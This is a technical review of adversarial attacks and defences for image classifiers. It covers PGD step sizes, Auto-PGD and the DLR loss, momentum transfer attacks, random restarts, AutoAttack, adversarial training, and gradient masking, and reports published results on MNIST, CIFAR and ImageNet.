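The team tested 12 networks that other researchers had trained to resist attacks, allowing up to 1,000 steps of size ε/4 per image. Cycle detection cut the number of steps by about 90% or more on four of the five ImageNet models and by 42% on the fifth. On the three CIFAR-10 models, it cut between 46% and 96% of the steps. It cut more than 95% on two of the four CIFAR-100 models but less than 2% on the other two, because on most of the images that resisted the attack, the search used all 1,000 steps without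 repeating itself.

For all 12 models, cycle detection did not change the robust accuracy, which is the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly under attack. This is expected from the argument about memory, since the skipped steps would only have revisited old points.

All of the savings come from images on which the attack fails. Successful attacks are usually quick, with a median of three steps or fewer on every model and a mean below eight. A few images need far more steps, so evaluators run long attacks on defended models. Doldo and colleagues estimate that a 1,000-step attack on the ImageNet test set needs about as many forward and backward passes as 100 rounds of training.

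Detecting a cycle saves computation but doesn't make the estimate more accurate, because a cycle proves only that the current search can find nothing more. The image may still be vulnerable. Suppose the network in the one-pixel example changes its answer once the loss has risen by 8.5. With α = 2, the attack visits 2, 4 and 2 again, detects the cycle and reports a failure, even though every δ between about 2.3 and 3.7 would have worked.

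### Auto-PGD: letting the search choose its step

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, attributed many overestimates of robustness to PGD's fixed step size and the loss it maximizes. They found that the loss levels off after a few steps unless the steps are extremely small, and that steps that small don't improve the results. A 1,000-step attack may therefore be hardly more severe a test than a 50-step one.

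Their replacement, Auto-PGD, begins with a step size of 2ε, the full width of the box, and shrinks it according to progress. Each move combines three quarters of the newly computed step with a quarter of the previous move. This carry-over, called momentum, keeps the search from reversing direction too abruptly. At set checkpoints, which in a 100-step run fall after steps 22, 41, 57, 70 and then at shorter intervals, the algorithm halves the step size if either of two conditions holds:

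- fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss;
- the step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint, and the best loss found has not improved since then.

After halving, the search resumes from the best point it has found. The user chooses only the number of steps.

On the one-pixel problem, ignoring momentum, a 100-step run starts with a step size of 16 and bounces between the two ends of the box. At step 22 it returns to δ = 0 and the step size drops to 8, which works no better. With a step size of 4, it reaches δ = 4, where the loss has risen by 8. With a step size of 2, it only alternates between δ = 4 and δ = 2. After step 70, the step size is 1 and the next move reaches the peak at δ = 3. Fixed-step PGD with α = 1 would have reached the peak in three steps, but only because that step size happens to suit this problem.

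The second change concerns the loss. The usual loss for a classifier is cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability the network gives the correct label. The network computes its probabilities from raw scores called logits. When p is very close to 1, the gradient of cross-entropy is so small that the computer rounds it to zero. The sign of zero is zero, so the attack doesn't change the pixels. This is a form of gradient masking, and it can happen even when the network is no harder to fool. For example, logits of 5, 3 and 1 give the first class a probability of 87%. If that class is correct, multiplying all three logits by 100 leaves every decision unchanged but makes the gradient round to zero in ordinary single-precision arithmetic.

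Croce and Hein proposed the difference of logits ratio (DLR) instead:

DLR = −(z_y − z_other) / (z₁ − z₃)

Here z_y is the logit of the correct class, z_other is the highest logit among the other classes, and z₁ and z₃ are the largest and third-largest logits overall. In the example, both sets of logits give −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5, because any common factor cancels. The value is positive only when a wrong class has the highest logit. The formula needs at least three classes, so it can't be used for a steering network that outputs a single number.

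The choice of loss can greatly change how much an attack lowers accuracy. One CIFAR-10 classifier had an accuracy of 81.3% on clean images and 79.7% under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, which makes it look very robust. A targeted version of Auto-PGD with the DLR loss reduced its accuracy to 41.2%.

Croce and Hein measured the gain from the new step rule by comparing Auto-PGD with six fixed-step versions of PGD, which used three step sizes with and without momentum. All the attacks had the same computational budget and were run on 43 models trained to resist L∞ attacks. A stronger attack leaves a lower robust accuracy. With cross-entropy, average robust accuracy was 54.84% under the best fixed-step version and 54.00% under Auto-PGD. With the DLR loss, the averages were 50.47% and 48.53%. The new step rule therefore lowered average robust accuracy by one or two percentage points, while switching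 from cross-entropy to the DLR loss lowered it by about four to five.

Auto-PGD also beat the best of the six versions on 32 of 43 individual models with the cross-entropy loss and on 35 with the DLR loss. It did worse mainly on models with masked gradients, where a fixed step of 2ε worked best. Croce and Hein suggest that such large steps act as a partly informed random search, which depends less on accurate gradients.

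Doldo and colleagues dispute this ranking. In their tests on seven CIFAR models, fixed-step PGD left a lower robust accuracy than Auto-PGD on five. However, one of their Auto-PGD figures is hard to reconcile with the earlier results. They report a robust accuracy of 69.35% on a CIFAR-10 network with a budget of 8/255, using 500 steps and five restarts, but Croce and Hein had obtained 61.74% on the same network and budget with 100 steps and no restarts. A larger search should not leave robust accuracy almost eight points higher, so the two set-ups probably differed. With Croce and Hein's figure, Auto-PGD would be slightly ahead of fixed-step PGD, for which Doldo and colleagues report 62.02% on that network.

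They have stronger evidence that plain PGD remains a useful first test. On four of the five ImageNet models, robust accuracy under PGD was within one percentage point of robust accuracy under a combination of attacks that needs much more computation. On CIFAR-100, the gap was as large as seven points.

### Better on one model, worse on the next

More steps almost always strengthen an attack on the model whose gradients the attacker uses, but they can make the resulting perturbation less effective against another model. In *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) measured both effects on 1,000 ImageNet images with a budget of 16 out of 255. They computed perturbations on Inception v3, using 10 steps for the iterative attacks, and tested them on that network and three others.

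| Success rate of attacks computed on Inception v3 | Inception v3 | Inception v4 | Inception-ResNet v2 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 72.3% | 28.2% | 26.2% | 25.3% |
| Iterative method | 100.0% | 22.8% | 19.9% | 16.2% |
| Iterative method with momentum | 100.0% | 48.8% | 48.0% | 35.6% |

The plain iterative method transferred worse than FGSM in 10 of the 12 transfer pairs formed by using each of the four networks in turn as the source. Dong and colleagues compare this to overfitting. Each network's decision boundary has its own irregularities, and a search that follows one network's gradient at every step can end in a small region where that network errs but others don't. When they raised the number of steps from 1 to 10, transfer success gradually fell.

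Their momentum attack, MI-FGSM, adds up past gradients instead of using only the latest one:

m ← μ · m + g/‖g‖₁

xᵗ⁺¹ = xᵗ + α · sign(m)

Dividing g by ‖g‖₁, the sum of its absolute values, gives every step's gradient equal weight. The factor μ sets how much of the earlier gradients to keep, and attacks transferred best with μ near 1, which keeps them in full.

Momentum makes successive steps point in more similar directions, which may help the search get past irregularities specific to one network. Dong and colleagues also offer the simpler explanation that steadier directions give perturbations with a larger L2 norm. They set α to ε/T, so under the plain method a pixel whose change reverses direction even once ends up short of its limit. Part of momentum's advantage may therefore come from making larger changes within the same limit.

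Computing the perturbation on several networks at once also improves transfer. Perturbations computed on the other three networks together fooled Inception v3 72.1% of the time with the plain iterative method and 87.9% of the time with momentum. Low transfer from plain PGD on a single substitute is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe from transfer attacks.

Ge, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima*, tested the related idea that a perturbation transfers better if the loss stays high around it instead of peaking sharply. They added a penalty for steep gradients near the adversarial example. This raised the average success rate against seven other models by 5.3% for the iterative method and 7.2% for the momentum version.

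## Random starts and restarts

An attack that starts at the clean image with a fixed step size takes the same path every time, so running it twice finds nothing new. Attackers get different paths by starting each run at a random point within the perturbation budget. They can repeat the attack as many times as their computing time allows.

### One random start or many runs

For a random start under an L∞ budget, the attacker draws each entry of δ uniformly between −ε and ε and clips the resulting image to valid pixel values. A restart repeats the whole attack from a new random start, and the attacker keeps the result that is worst for the model on each input. Papers usually count the first run as a restart, so "20 restarts" means 20 runs in total.

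Sheatsley and colleagues call PGD's random start "Random-Restart", which can be confusing because PGD as they describe it uses this step only once. The random start brought no benefit in one of their tests, which ranked 192 L∞ attacks on an MNIST classifier by the smallest budget that pushed accuracy below 1%. The iterative method needed a budget of 0.28 and ranked 40th, while the same attack with a random start needed 0.29 and ranked 49th.

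A random point in the box is typically at an L2 distance of about ε√(n/3) from the clean image, or 58% of the distance to the farthest corner. Random changes have little effect on the loss, so the search starts far from the clean image but with about the same loss.

A random start can also make a single run worse. If climbing the loss from the clean image leads to its highest peak, an attack that starts at the clean image finds that peak every time, while one that starts at a random point may miss it. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, use both kinds of start. Their attack, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. Its first run starts at the clean image, and later runs start at random points half as far from that image as the closest adversarial example found so far.

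### Counting the worst run for each image

A network is robust on an image only if no permitted perturbation changes its answer, so one successful run is enough to show that it isn't. Suppose an evaluator attacks four images three times each:

| Image | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | correct | correct | correct | correct |
| B | wrong | correct | correct | wrong |
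| C | correct | wrong | correct | wrong |
| D | correct | correct | wrong | wrong |
| Accuracy | 75% | 75% | 75% | 25% |

Accuracy averages 75% over the runs and is also 75% in the worst single run. Robust accuracy is 25%, because the attacker may use a different run for each image. More runs can lower this figure but can't raise it. It is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, since another run might still make the model misclassify image A.

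If one run succeeds on image i with probability pᵢ, then R independent runs all fail on it with probability (1 − pᵢ)ᴿ. Expected robust accuracy is the average of these probabilities over all images. Two networks with the same accuracy under a single run can therefore have very different accuracies under several. For example, if each run has a 25% chance of succeeding on any given image, a network's accuracy is 75% after one run but only about 6% after ten. Another network's accuracy stays at 75% after ten runs if every run succeeds on the same quarter of the images and fails on the rest.

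### A second peak

The one-pixel example from the discussion of step sizes had only one peak. Let the change in the loss now be the larger of two curves:

6δ − δ² and 20 − (δ + 6)²

The budget is again 8. The first curve peaks at δ = 3, where the loss has risen by 9, and the second at δ = −6, where it has risen by 20. The curves cross at δ = −8/9, the bottom of the valley between the peaks.

At the clean value, δ = 0, the gradient is 6, so the attack moves right. With α = 2 it again alternates between 2 and 4, and no number of smaller steps would take it across the valley. If the network changes its answer only when the loss has risen by 15, the image appears safe under this attack, although an adversarial example exists.

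A random start succeeds if it lands to the left of the valley. That part of the box is 64/9 wide, out of a total width of 16, so the probability is 4/9, or about 0.44. From any point there, PGD with α = 2 gets within 1 of the peak at −6, where the loss has risen by at least 19. The chance that at least one of R runs succeeds is

1 − (5/9)ᴿ

The chance that at least one run reaches the high peak is 69% for two runs, 95% for five and 99.7% for ten. The number of runs needed depends on how much of the box leads to that peak. If only one starting point in a thousand led there, five runs would succeed about 0.5% of the time, and a 95% chance would take about 3,000 runs.

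### 100,000 runs on a single image

Mądry and colleagues used restarts to explore the loss around real images. They studied classifiers for MNIST and CIFAR-10, some trained normally and others on adversarial examples. They plotted 20 runs of PGD from random points around the same image. The loss rose similarly in every run and levelled off after a few steps.

They then took five images from each dataset and ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each one until the loss stopped rising. The final loss values for each image were tightly concentrated, with no extreme outliers. But the runs ended in different places. The L2 distances between the end points were close to those expected between random points in the box, and the angles between the perturbations were close to 90 degrees. The loss dipped along a straight line between two maxima but stayed well above its value at a random point.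 The box therefore seems to contain many separate peaks of nearly the same height.

On such a network, a few restarts should come close to the best result that a gradient-based attack can find. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no other attack based only on gradients of the loss would find inputs with much higher loss than PGD does. They called PGD a "universal" first-order adversary. A first-order attack uses gradients but no information about how they change.

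This result comes from ten images and a handful of networks and has not been proven in general, and the team acknowledged that isolated higher peaks could exist. Restarts can miss a peak if few starting points lead to it. If a fraction q of the box leads to a higher peak, all 100,000 runs miss it with probability (1 − q)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, which is 37% for q = 1/100,000. In many dimensions, even a wide region can fill only a tiny fraction of the box. A region half as wide as the box along each of the 784 pixels of an MNIST image fills about one part in 10²³⁶ of it.

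Runs that reach similar loss values can still end with different labels. If an image's peaks all lie near the loss at which the network changes its answer, a slightly higher peak can be enough to change it. On the adversarially trained MNIST network, using 20 runs instead of one reduced accuracy from 93.2% to 90.4% with 40 steps per run, and from 91.8% to 89.3% with 100. Both reductions are under three percentage points, which is consistent with many peaks of similar height.

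### Defences that hid their weakness from single runs

Other networks have a much less regular loss. In *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) proposed training networks to give similar logits, the raw class scores, to both images in a pair. They reported that pairing each clean image with its adversarial version raised accuracy under white-box PGD on ImageNet from 1.5% to 27.9%. They also proposed two versions that take less computation because they need no adversarial examples during training. Clean logit pairing uses pairs of clean images, and logit squeezing penalises large logits.

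In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) trained their own networks with the two methods that need less computation and attacked them on 1,000 MNIST images. The perturbation budget was 76.5 on a 0 to 255 scale, or 0.3 on a 0 to 1 scale. They first used common default settings of 40 steps of size 2.55, then 200 steps of size 50, and then repeated the stronger attack 10,000 times.

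| Accuracy under attack (MNIST) | Default settings, 1 run | Larger and more steps, 1 run | Same settings, 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| Adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |
| Adversarial training with adversarial logit pairing | 96.6% | 93.8% | 85.7% |

Restarts do not explain the change from the first column to the second. Forty steps of 2.55 can change a pixel's value by at most 102, but a value that starts at one edge of the box may have to change by 153 to reach the other. A random start can double the distance PGD has to cover, so a step size and step count chosen for a clean start may be too small for a random one.

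Restarts alone account for the change from the second column to the third. They cut accuracy with logit squeezing from 39.0% to 5.0%, so about a third of all the images survived the first run but not the other 9,999. The adversarially trained network lost less than five percentage points. Adding adversarial logit pairing to adversarial training seemed to help under one run, but after 10,000 runs the combination was 2.3 points less accurate than adversarial training alone.

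Mosbach and colleagues plotted the loss around individual images and found that logit pairing could create many local peaks, which stop a gradient search early, an effect called gradient masking. They also plotted, for single images, the final losses of 10,000 attack runs against a network trained with clean logit pairing. On MNIST, a loss above −ln 0.1, about 2.3, guarantees an error, because the correct digit then has a probability below 10% and another digit must be more probable. For some images, only runs with a favourable starting point exceeded this loss.

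Restarts mattered less on their CIFAR-10 networks. The network trained with logit squeezing had an accuracy of 27.0% under the attack's default settings, 7.0% after they tuned the steps, and 1.7% after 100 runs. On Tiny ImageNet, they attacked a network that Kannan and colleagues had released. Its accuracy fell from 31.8% to 10.0% with tuned steps and to 3.6% with 100 runs.

These results are compatible with those of Mądry and colleagues, who examined other networks, but they show that an evaluator can't assume a new defence has a regular loss. A sharp fall in accuracy after more restarts suggests that the gradients are misleading and that even the lower figure may be too high.

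### More runs, longer runs or better starts

Nearly all the computation in an attack goes into gradients, so the total is roughly proportional to the number of steps multiplied by the number of runs. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) suggests first tuning the step size, the loss and the update rule with a single run, then using the remaining computation for restarts. On the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, raising the number of steps from 40 to 100 cut accuracy by 1.4 points and took two and a half times the computation. Using 20 runs of 40 steps cut it by 2.8 points but took 20 times the computation, so on this network it was better to lengthen the run before adding restarts.

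The benefit of more restarts depends on the norm as well as the network. Croce and Hein compared 10 and 100 runs of FAB on six MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, with five budgets each. Going from 10 to 100 runs lowered average robust accuracy only from 46.18% to 45.47% under L∞ budgets, but from 33.26% to 29.46% under budgets on the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute pixel changes.

Uniform random starts have a weakness that makes many of the runs redundant. The starting images differ, but the network's outputs for them may be almost the same. Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020), in *Diversity Can Be Transferred*, therefore choose starting points by their effect on the output. Their method, output-diversified initialisation, has three stages:

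1. Draw a random weight between −1 and 1 for each logit.
2. Take two gradient steps that increase the weighted sum of the logits, staying inside the budget.
3. Run PGD from the resulting point, and draw new weights for the next run.

One set of weights might push the network towards "ship" and away from "cat", and the next might do the opposite. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the average distance between the outputs at two starting points was 6.41 with this method and 0.38 with uniform starts. Adding two ordinary PGD steps to the uniform starts raised the distance only to 0.43, so the variety comes from the random weights and not just from the extra steps.

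Tashiro and colleagues compared the two kinds of start with 20 runs each, counting the two extra steps as part of the computation. The better starts lowered accuracy from 46.06% to 44.45% on CIFAR-10 and from 43.5% to 42.3% on ImageNet. On MNIST accuracy fell only from 90.31% to 90.21%. The CIFAR-10 attack used 400 gradient computations per image. Gowal and colleagues had achieved a slightly weaker result on the same network, 44.51%, with carefully tuned ordinary PGD that used 180,000 gradient computations per image, about 450 times as many.

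*Enhancing Output Diversity Improves Conjugate Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (2024) describes an attack meant to produce the same variety without restarts. The attack follows the sign of the conjugate gradient, which combines the latest gradient with earlier search directions.

### A separate run for each wrong class

Restarts can also vary the loss. An ordinary attack on a classifier tries to raise whichever wrong class is currently closest to winning, and it may pursue a class that can't win within the budget. Gowal and colleagues proposed a multi-targeted attack that gives each wrong class t its own run and maximises

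z_t − z_y

where z_t and z_y are the logits of that class and the correct one. Any wrong label counts as a success, whichever class the run was aimed at.

Suppose the two curves in the one-pixel example belong to different wrong classes. A run that starts at the clean image and climbs only the second curve has an initial gradient of −12, so it moves left. With α = 2, it reaches the peak of 20 in three steps. Two runs, one per class, therefore always find both peaks, while two random starts on the combined loss find the higher one only 69% of the time.

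Gowal and colleagues proved a general version of this. If the logits are linear functions of the input throughout the budget, every difference z_t − z_y is also linear, so gradient steps can't get stuck on a lower peak, and one run per wrong class is guaranteed to find the worst perturbation. The ordinary loss takes the largest of these differences and can have several peaks even when each difference has only one. In a million random linear problems with one input and three classes, ordinary PGD with two random starts found an adversarial example in 96.16% of the cases where one existed. When only one of the two wrong classes could outscore the correct class, it succeeded 92.39% of the time.

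Real networks aren't linear, but adversarially trained ones can be nearly linear within the budget. On four CIFAR-10 networks, Gowal and colleagues found that ordinary PGD stopped improving with more restarts, and that the multi-targeted attack with one run per class beat ordinary PGD with hundreds of runs. With equal computation, the multi-targeted attack lowered the accuracy of the network of Mądry and colleagues to 44.05%, and ordinary PGD lowered it to 44.51%. Output-diversified starts later reached 44.00% with a sixtieth of the computation, only about five images in 10,000 below the multi-targeted result.

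On MNIST the order was reversed, with ordinary PGD reducing accuracy to 88.21% and the multi-targeted attack to 88.43%. Gowal and colleagues found that the MNIST network was far from linear around the test images, so varied starting points helped more than separate targets.

Switching losses during a run can strengthen PGD even without random starts. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) tests this with PGD started at the clean image. No single loss was reliable on every network. Combining cross-entropy with a second loss lowered average robust accuracy by 1.05 or 1.39 percentage points, depending on the second loss.

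### AutoAttack and current practice

Evaluators who must choose step sizes, losses and restarts for each defence can easily choose badly. Croce and Hein fixed these choices in AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that needs no tuning:

- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy loss and one run;
- Auto-PGD with a targeted form of the DLR loss and one run for each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes;
- a targeted version of FAB, again with nine classes;
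- Square Attack, a random search that uses the network's scores but no gradients, with 5,000 queries.

Each gradient-based run in AutoAttack takes 100 steps. AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if all four attacks fail, so it takes the per-image minimum across different kinds of attack, not just across repeated runs of one attack.

Croce and Hein chose nine target classes instead of random restarts after testing both. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, Auto-PGD with nine target classes lowered robust accuracy more than the untargeted version with five random restarts in 35 of 36 cases. The comparison somewhat favours the targeted version, because nine runs need almost twice as much computation as five. On MNIST, restarts did better on six of nine networks, which agrees with the earlier results for that dataset.

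One CIFAR-10 defence shows the value of combining attacks. The network classified 79.28% of clean images correctly, and FAB did not lower that figure, so more restarts of FAB alone might never have revealed the problem. Accuracy was 39.99% under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, 32.34% under the targeted version and 20.44% under Square Attack. Under all four together it was 18.50%, because other attacks succeeded on some images that Square Attack, the strongest, missed.

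AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for 48 of 49 defended networks without random components. The difference exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 of them and 30 points for eight. For the remaining network, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher than that of the original evaluation, which had used 180 restarts of 200 steps each.

The set then became a common reference. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes RobustBench, a public leaderboard that lists more than 120 defended networks, with each network's accuracy under AutoAttack beside the best known estimate. Evaluators also still use restarts, as Doldo and colleagues did in their 2025 tests.

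Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not as proof of robustness. Much of AutoAttack assumes that the model is a classifier. A steering network with one output has no wrong classes to target, and output-diversified starts can only push its prediction up or down. An evaluator therefore has to rely more on the step size, the number of steps and the number of random starts.

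## Models that resist one step and fail against many

A network can classify 95% of images correctly under FGSM and none under PGD with the same perturbation budget. Mądry and colleagues measured this on CIFAR-10 by training versions of a wide residual network separately on ordinary, FGSM and PGD images. They attacked each version on all 10,000 test images with a budget of 8 out of 255.

| Training images | Clean accuracy | Under FGSM | Under PGD, 7 steps | Under PGD, 20 steps |
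|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

An evaluator who tried only FGSM would rank the FGSM-trained network far above the PGD-trained one. Under PGD, the order reverses, and the FGSM-trained network scores slightly below the undefended one. A network a tenth as wide, also trained with FGSM, showed the same pattern, with 90.9% accuracy under FGSM and 0.0% under PGD.

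### A minimum over a maximum

Both defended networks come from adversarial training, which means training a network on adversarial examples computed against it as it learns. Mądry and colleagues write the goal as a minimum over a maximum:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of J(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is the training, which adjusts the weights θ to lower the loss on the attacked images. In practice, the program alternates between the two, attacking each batch of images using the current weights and then updating the weights on the results.

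The update ignores that changing the weights also changes the worst perturbation. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth losses. If a single perturbation δ* gives the maximum, the gradient of the maximum with respect to θ equals the gradient of J with δ held at δ*. These conditions don't hold in practice, because ReLU units put kinks in the loss and PGD finds only approximate maxima. Even so, the adversarial loss fell consistently when Mądry and colleagues trained this way.

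If the inner maximum is close to zero for an image, no permitted perturbation can fool the network on it. That guarantee fails when training uses a weak attack to estimate the maximum, because it may then lower the loss only for the perturbations the attack produces, rather than throughout the budget. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) call this outcome a degenerate minimum in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*.

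In the earlier one-pixel example, FGSM jumps over the peak in the loss, so training on its result does little to lower that peak. PGD with small steps reaches the peak, and training on its result lowers it.

### What PGD training achieved

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven PGD steps of size 2 from a random start. They used no restarts, because each image gets a new random start each time it comes up. Each weight update needs eight forward and backward passes, seven for the attack and one for the weights, compared with two for FGSM training and one for ordinary training.

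PGD training also needs a large enough network. Some small networks learned to classify clean images under ordinary training but predicted the same class for every image under PGD training. On CIFAR-10, the wide network reached 45.8% accuracy under 20-step PGD and the narrow one 43.7%.

The MNIST results look much better. With a budget of 0.3, an ordinarily trained network classified 99.2% of clean digits correctly but only 6.4% under FGSM. A PGD-trained network classified 98.8% of clean digits correctly, 95.6% under FGSM, and 89.3% under PGD with restarts. FGSM training gave no protection against PGD at large budgets. At smaller budgets, the loss is often close to linear, so FGSM finds nearly the same perturbations as PGD and is a reasonable attack to train on.

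MNIST may be a special case, though. Mądry and colleagues found that the first layer of their PGD-trained network used only 3 of its 32 filters, and each of those had a single non-zero weight. The layer had become a set of brightness thresholds. Most MNIST pixels are nearly black or nearly white, and a pixel far enough below a threshold gives an output of zero however the attacker changes it within the budget.

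Tramèr and colleagues report that rounding the pixels to black or white gives similar robustness without adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues built the network's techniques into models by hand, but a simple PGD attack fooled those models on every test image. No comparable shortcut works for photographs, so the CIFAR-10 results are a better guide to what adversarial training can do for camera images.

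### Images that give away their labels

The FGSM-trained network in the table above classified 95.1% of attacked images correctly and 90.3% of clean ones. Kurakin and colleagues had already seen the same pattern on ImageNet. Their Inception v3 network, trained on FGSM images, classified 88.7% of images attacked with FGSM at ε = 8 correctly and 76.6% of clean ones.

"Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale" calls this effect label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its gradient, and a single step turns that label into a simple, predictable pattern. A network trained on these patterns can learn to read the label from them. The paper defines a label as leaked if the network classifies an image correctly when the attack used the true label but incorrectly when it did not.

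The effect disappeared when the attack didn't use the true label. It also disappeared when the attack took many steps, presumably because the perturbations are more varied. Kurakin and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to replace the true label with the network's prediction. On MNIST they found only 79 leaked labels among 10,000 test images, few enough that earlier researchers had missed them.

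Label leaking can't be the whole explanation for the collapse under PGD. Kurakin and colleagues also trained a network on a one-step attack that targets the least likely label and never uses the true one. At ε = 8, this network classified 74.5% of images correctly under that attack, compared with 27.2% for an undefended network, and lost only 0.8 percentage points on clean images. Under the iterative version of the same attack, its accuracy was 3.0%, close to the undefended network's 1.8%. Under the basic iterative method, its accuracy was 23.5%, slightly below the undefended network's 26.4%.

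### Gradients that point the wrong way

Tramèr and colleagues examined the same network and found gradient masking. One step reached 19% of the loss that an iterative attack reached on an ordinary Inception v3, and 7% on the adversarially trained one. The adversarially trained network's gradients were longer on average (0.17, compared with 0.10 for the ordinary network), but they were a poor guide to where the loss was high. Plots of the loss showed sharp curvature close to the clean image.

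To get away from this region, the team put a small random step before the gradient step:

x′ = x + α · sign(random normal noise)

x_adv = x′ + (ε − α) · sign(∇J(x′, y))

The two steps together stay within the budget, and the attack still computes only one gradient. On ImageNet, the team used the least-likely-label version of this attack with α = ε/2 and a budget of 16/256.

| Error rate under attack | Ordinary Inception v3 | Trained on one-step attacks |
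|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| Random step, then one gradient step | 80.0% | 64.8% |
| Two gradient steps | 86.3% | 58.3% |

On the trained network, a random first step worked better than a first step along the gradient at the clean image. On the ordinary network, taking both steps along the gradient still worked better.

Because of masking, a model that resists one-step attacks can still be vulnerable to attackers without access to its weights. Kurakin and colleagues had expected such a model to be fairly safe from these attackers, because iterative attacks transfer poorly between networks. Tramèr and colleagues computed one-step perturbations on a different network, Inception v4, and these caused an error rate of 36.3% on the trained network, compared with 26.6% for perturbations from its own gradients. The gap was much larger for the FGSM-trained CIFAR-10 network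 of Mądry and colleagues, whose accuracy was 95.1% under FGSM with its own gradients and 53.7% with the gradients of an ordinarily trained network.

As a remedy, Tramèr and colleagues took some of the training perturbations from other networks with fixed weights. The network being trained can't weaken those perturbations by distorting its own gradients. This method, ensemble adversarial training, lowered the highest error rate under transfer attacks from 40.8% to about 34%, but the network still failed against white-box iterative attacks.

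### When PGD fails too

PGD gets past a small region of distorted gradients around the clean image because it recomputes the gradient after leaving that region. A network whose gradients are useless everywhere can defeat PGD as well. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) tested nine defences from the machine-learning conference ICLR 2018 and found that seven had designs that inevitably masked the gradient.

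Some of these defences process the image with an operation that has no usable derivative. If the operation changes the image only slightly, an attacker can run it normally in the forward pass and treat it as the identity function in the backward pass. The resulting gradient is approximate, but good enough over many steps. Other defences transform the image at random, so the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws. A third group runs the image through so many computations that the gradient vanishes or explodes. The attacker avoids this by rewriting the problem in other variables.

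With these methods, Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven defences completely and one partially. Without added adversarial training, accuracy fell to between 0% and 9% for six defences and to 55% for the seventh. The PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy, and Athalye's team found no sign of gradient masking in it.

Athalye and colleagues also list results that should make an evaluator suspicious:

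- a one-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one;
- a black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box one;
- random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none;
- an attack with no limit on the perturbation fails on some images;
- a larger budget doesn't raise the success rate.

A white-box iterative attack that works properly should produce none of these. No single check is enough. The FGSM-trained networks pass the first, because PGD easily beats FGSM on them, but the transfer results show that they fail the second when the evaluator uses FGSM.

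### Training with one step after all

Because PGD training takes a lot of compute, researchers kept trying to make one-step training work. Tramèr and colleagues trained an MNIST network on their random-step attack. The network classified over 90% of digits correctly under that attack but 18.0% under 20-step PGD.

In *Fast is better than free* (2020), Wong and colleagues had more success with a different kind of noise, PGD's random start. They then took one FGSM step and clipped the result back to the box. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), their CIFAR-10 network has a robust accuracy of 43.21% on the RobustBench leaderboard. Mądry and colleagues' network, trained with seven steps, kept about 44% accuracy under the strongest attacks described earlier, so training with one step came close while using about a quarter of the passes per update.

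Wong and colleagues also gave the name "catastrophic overfitting" to a failure of such training in which accuracy under PGD suddenly drops to 0%, even on the training images. *SORA* (2026) adds that this takes only a few epochs (passes through the training data) and that accuracy under FGSM rises rapidly at the same time. The training loss doesn't show this drop because it measures error only on images attacked in one step. Wong and colleagues therefore ran PGD on a small batch during training and stopped when accuracy on that batch collapsed.

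A random start often only postpones the collapse. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), it delayed failure on CIFAR-10 from about epoch 20 to about epoch 70. Larger perturbation budgets make failure more likely. In *Make Some Noise* (2022), de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues found that training with a random start failed at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and at 6/255 on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. Wong and colleagues had succeeded at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, so the outcome there seems to depend on details such as the length of training and the learning rate.

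The collapse is visible in the loss. *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020) reports the losses of a wide network during FGSM training. Early on, FGSM and PGD images had similar losses, but by the end the loss on PGD images was far higher. Under PGD training the gap stayed small. De Jorge and colleagues cite earlier work by Kim and colleagues, who found a sharp peak in the loss along the FGSM direction. FGSM jumps over this peak, as in the one-pixel example. Gradients at neighbouring points also begin to differ, so the gradient at the clean image no longer describes the loss across the surrounding box.

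### Why did the random start help?

Wong and colleagues suggested that random starts help by making the training perturbations more varied. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) dispute this in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*. They argue that random starts help by making the perturbations shorter, since FGSM's linear estimate is more accurate over short distances.

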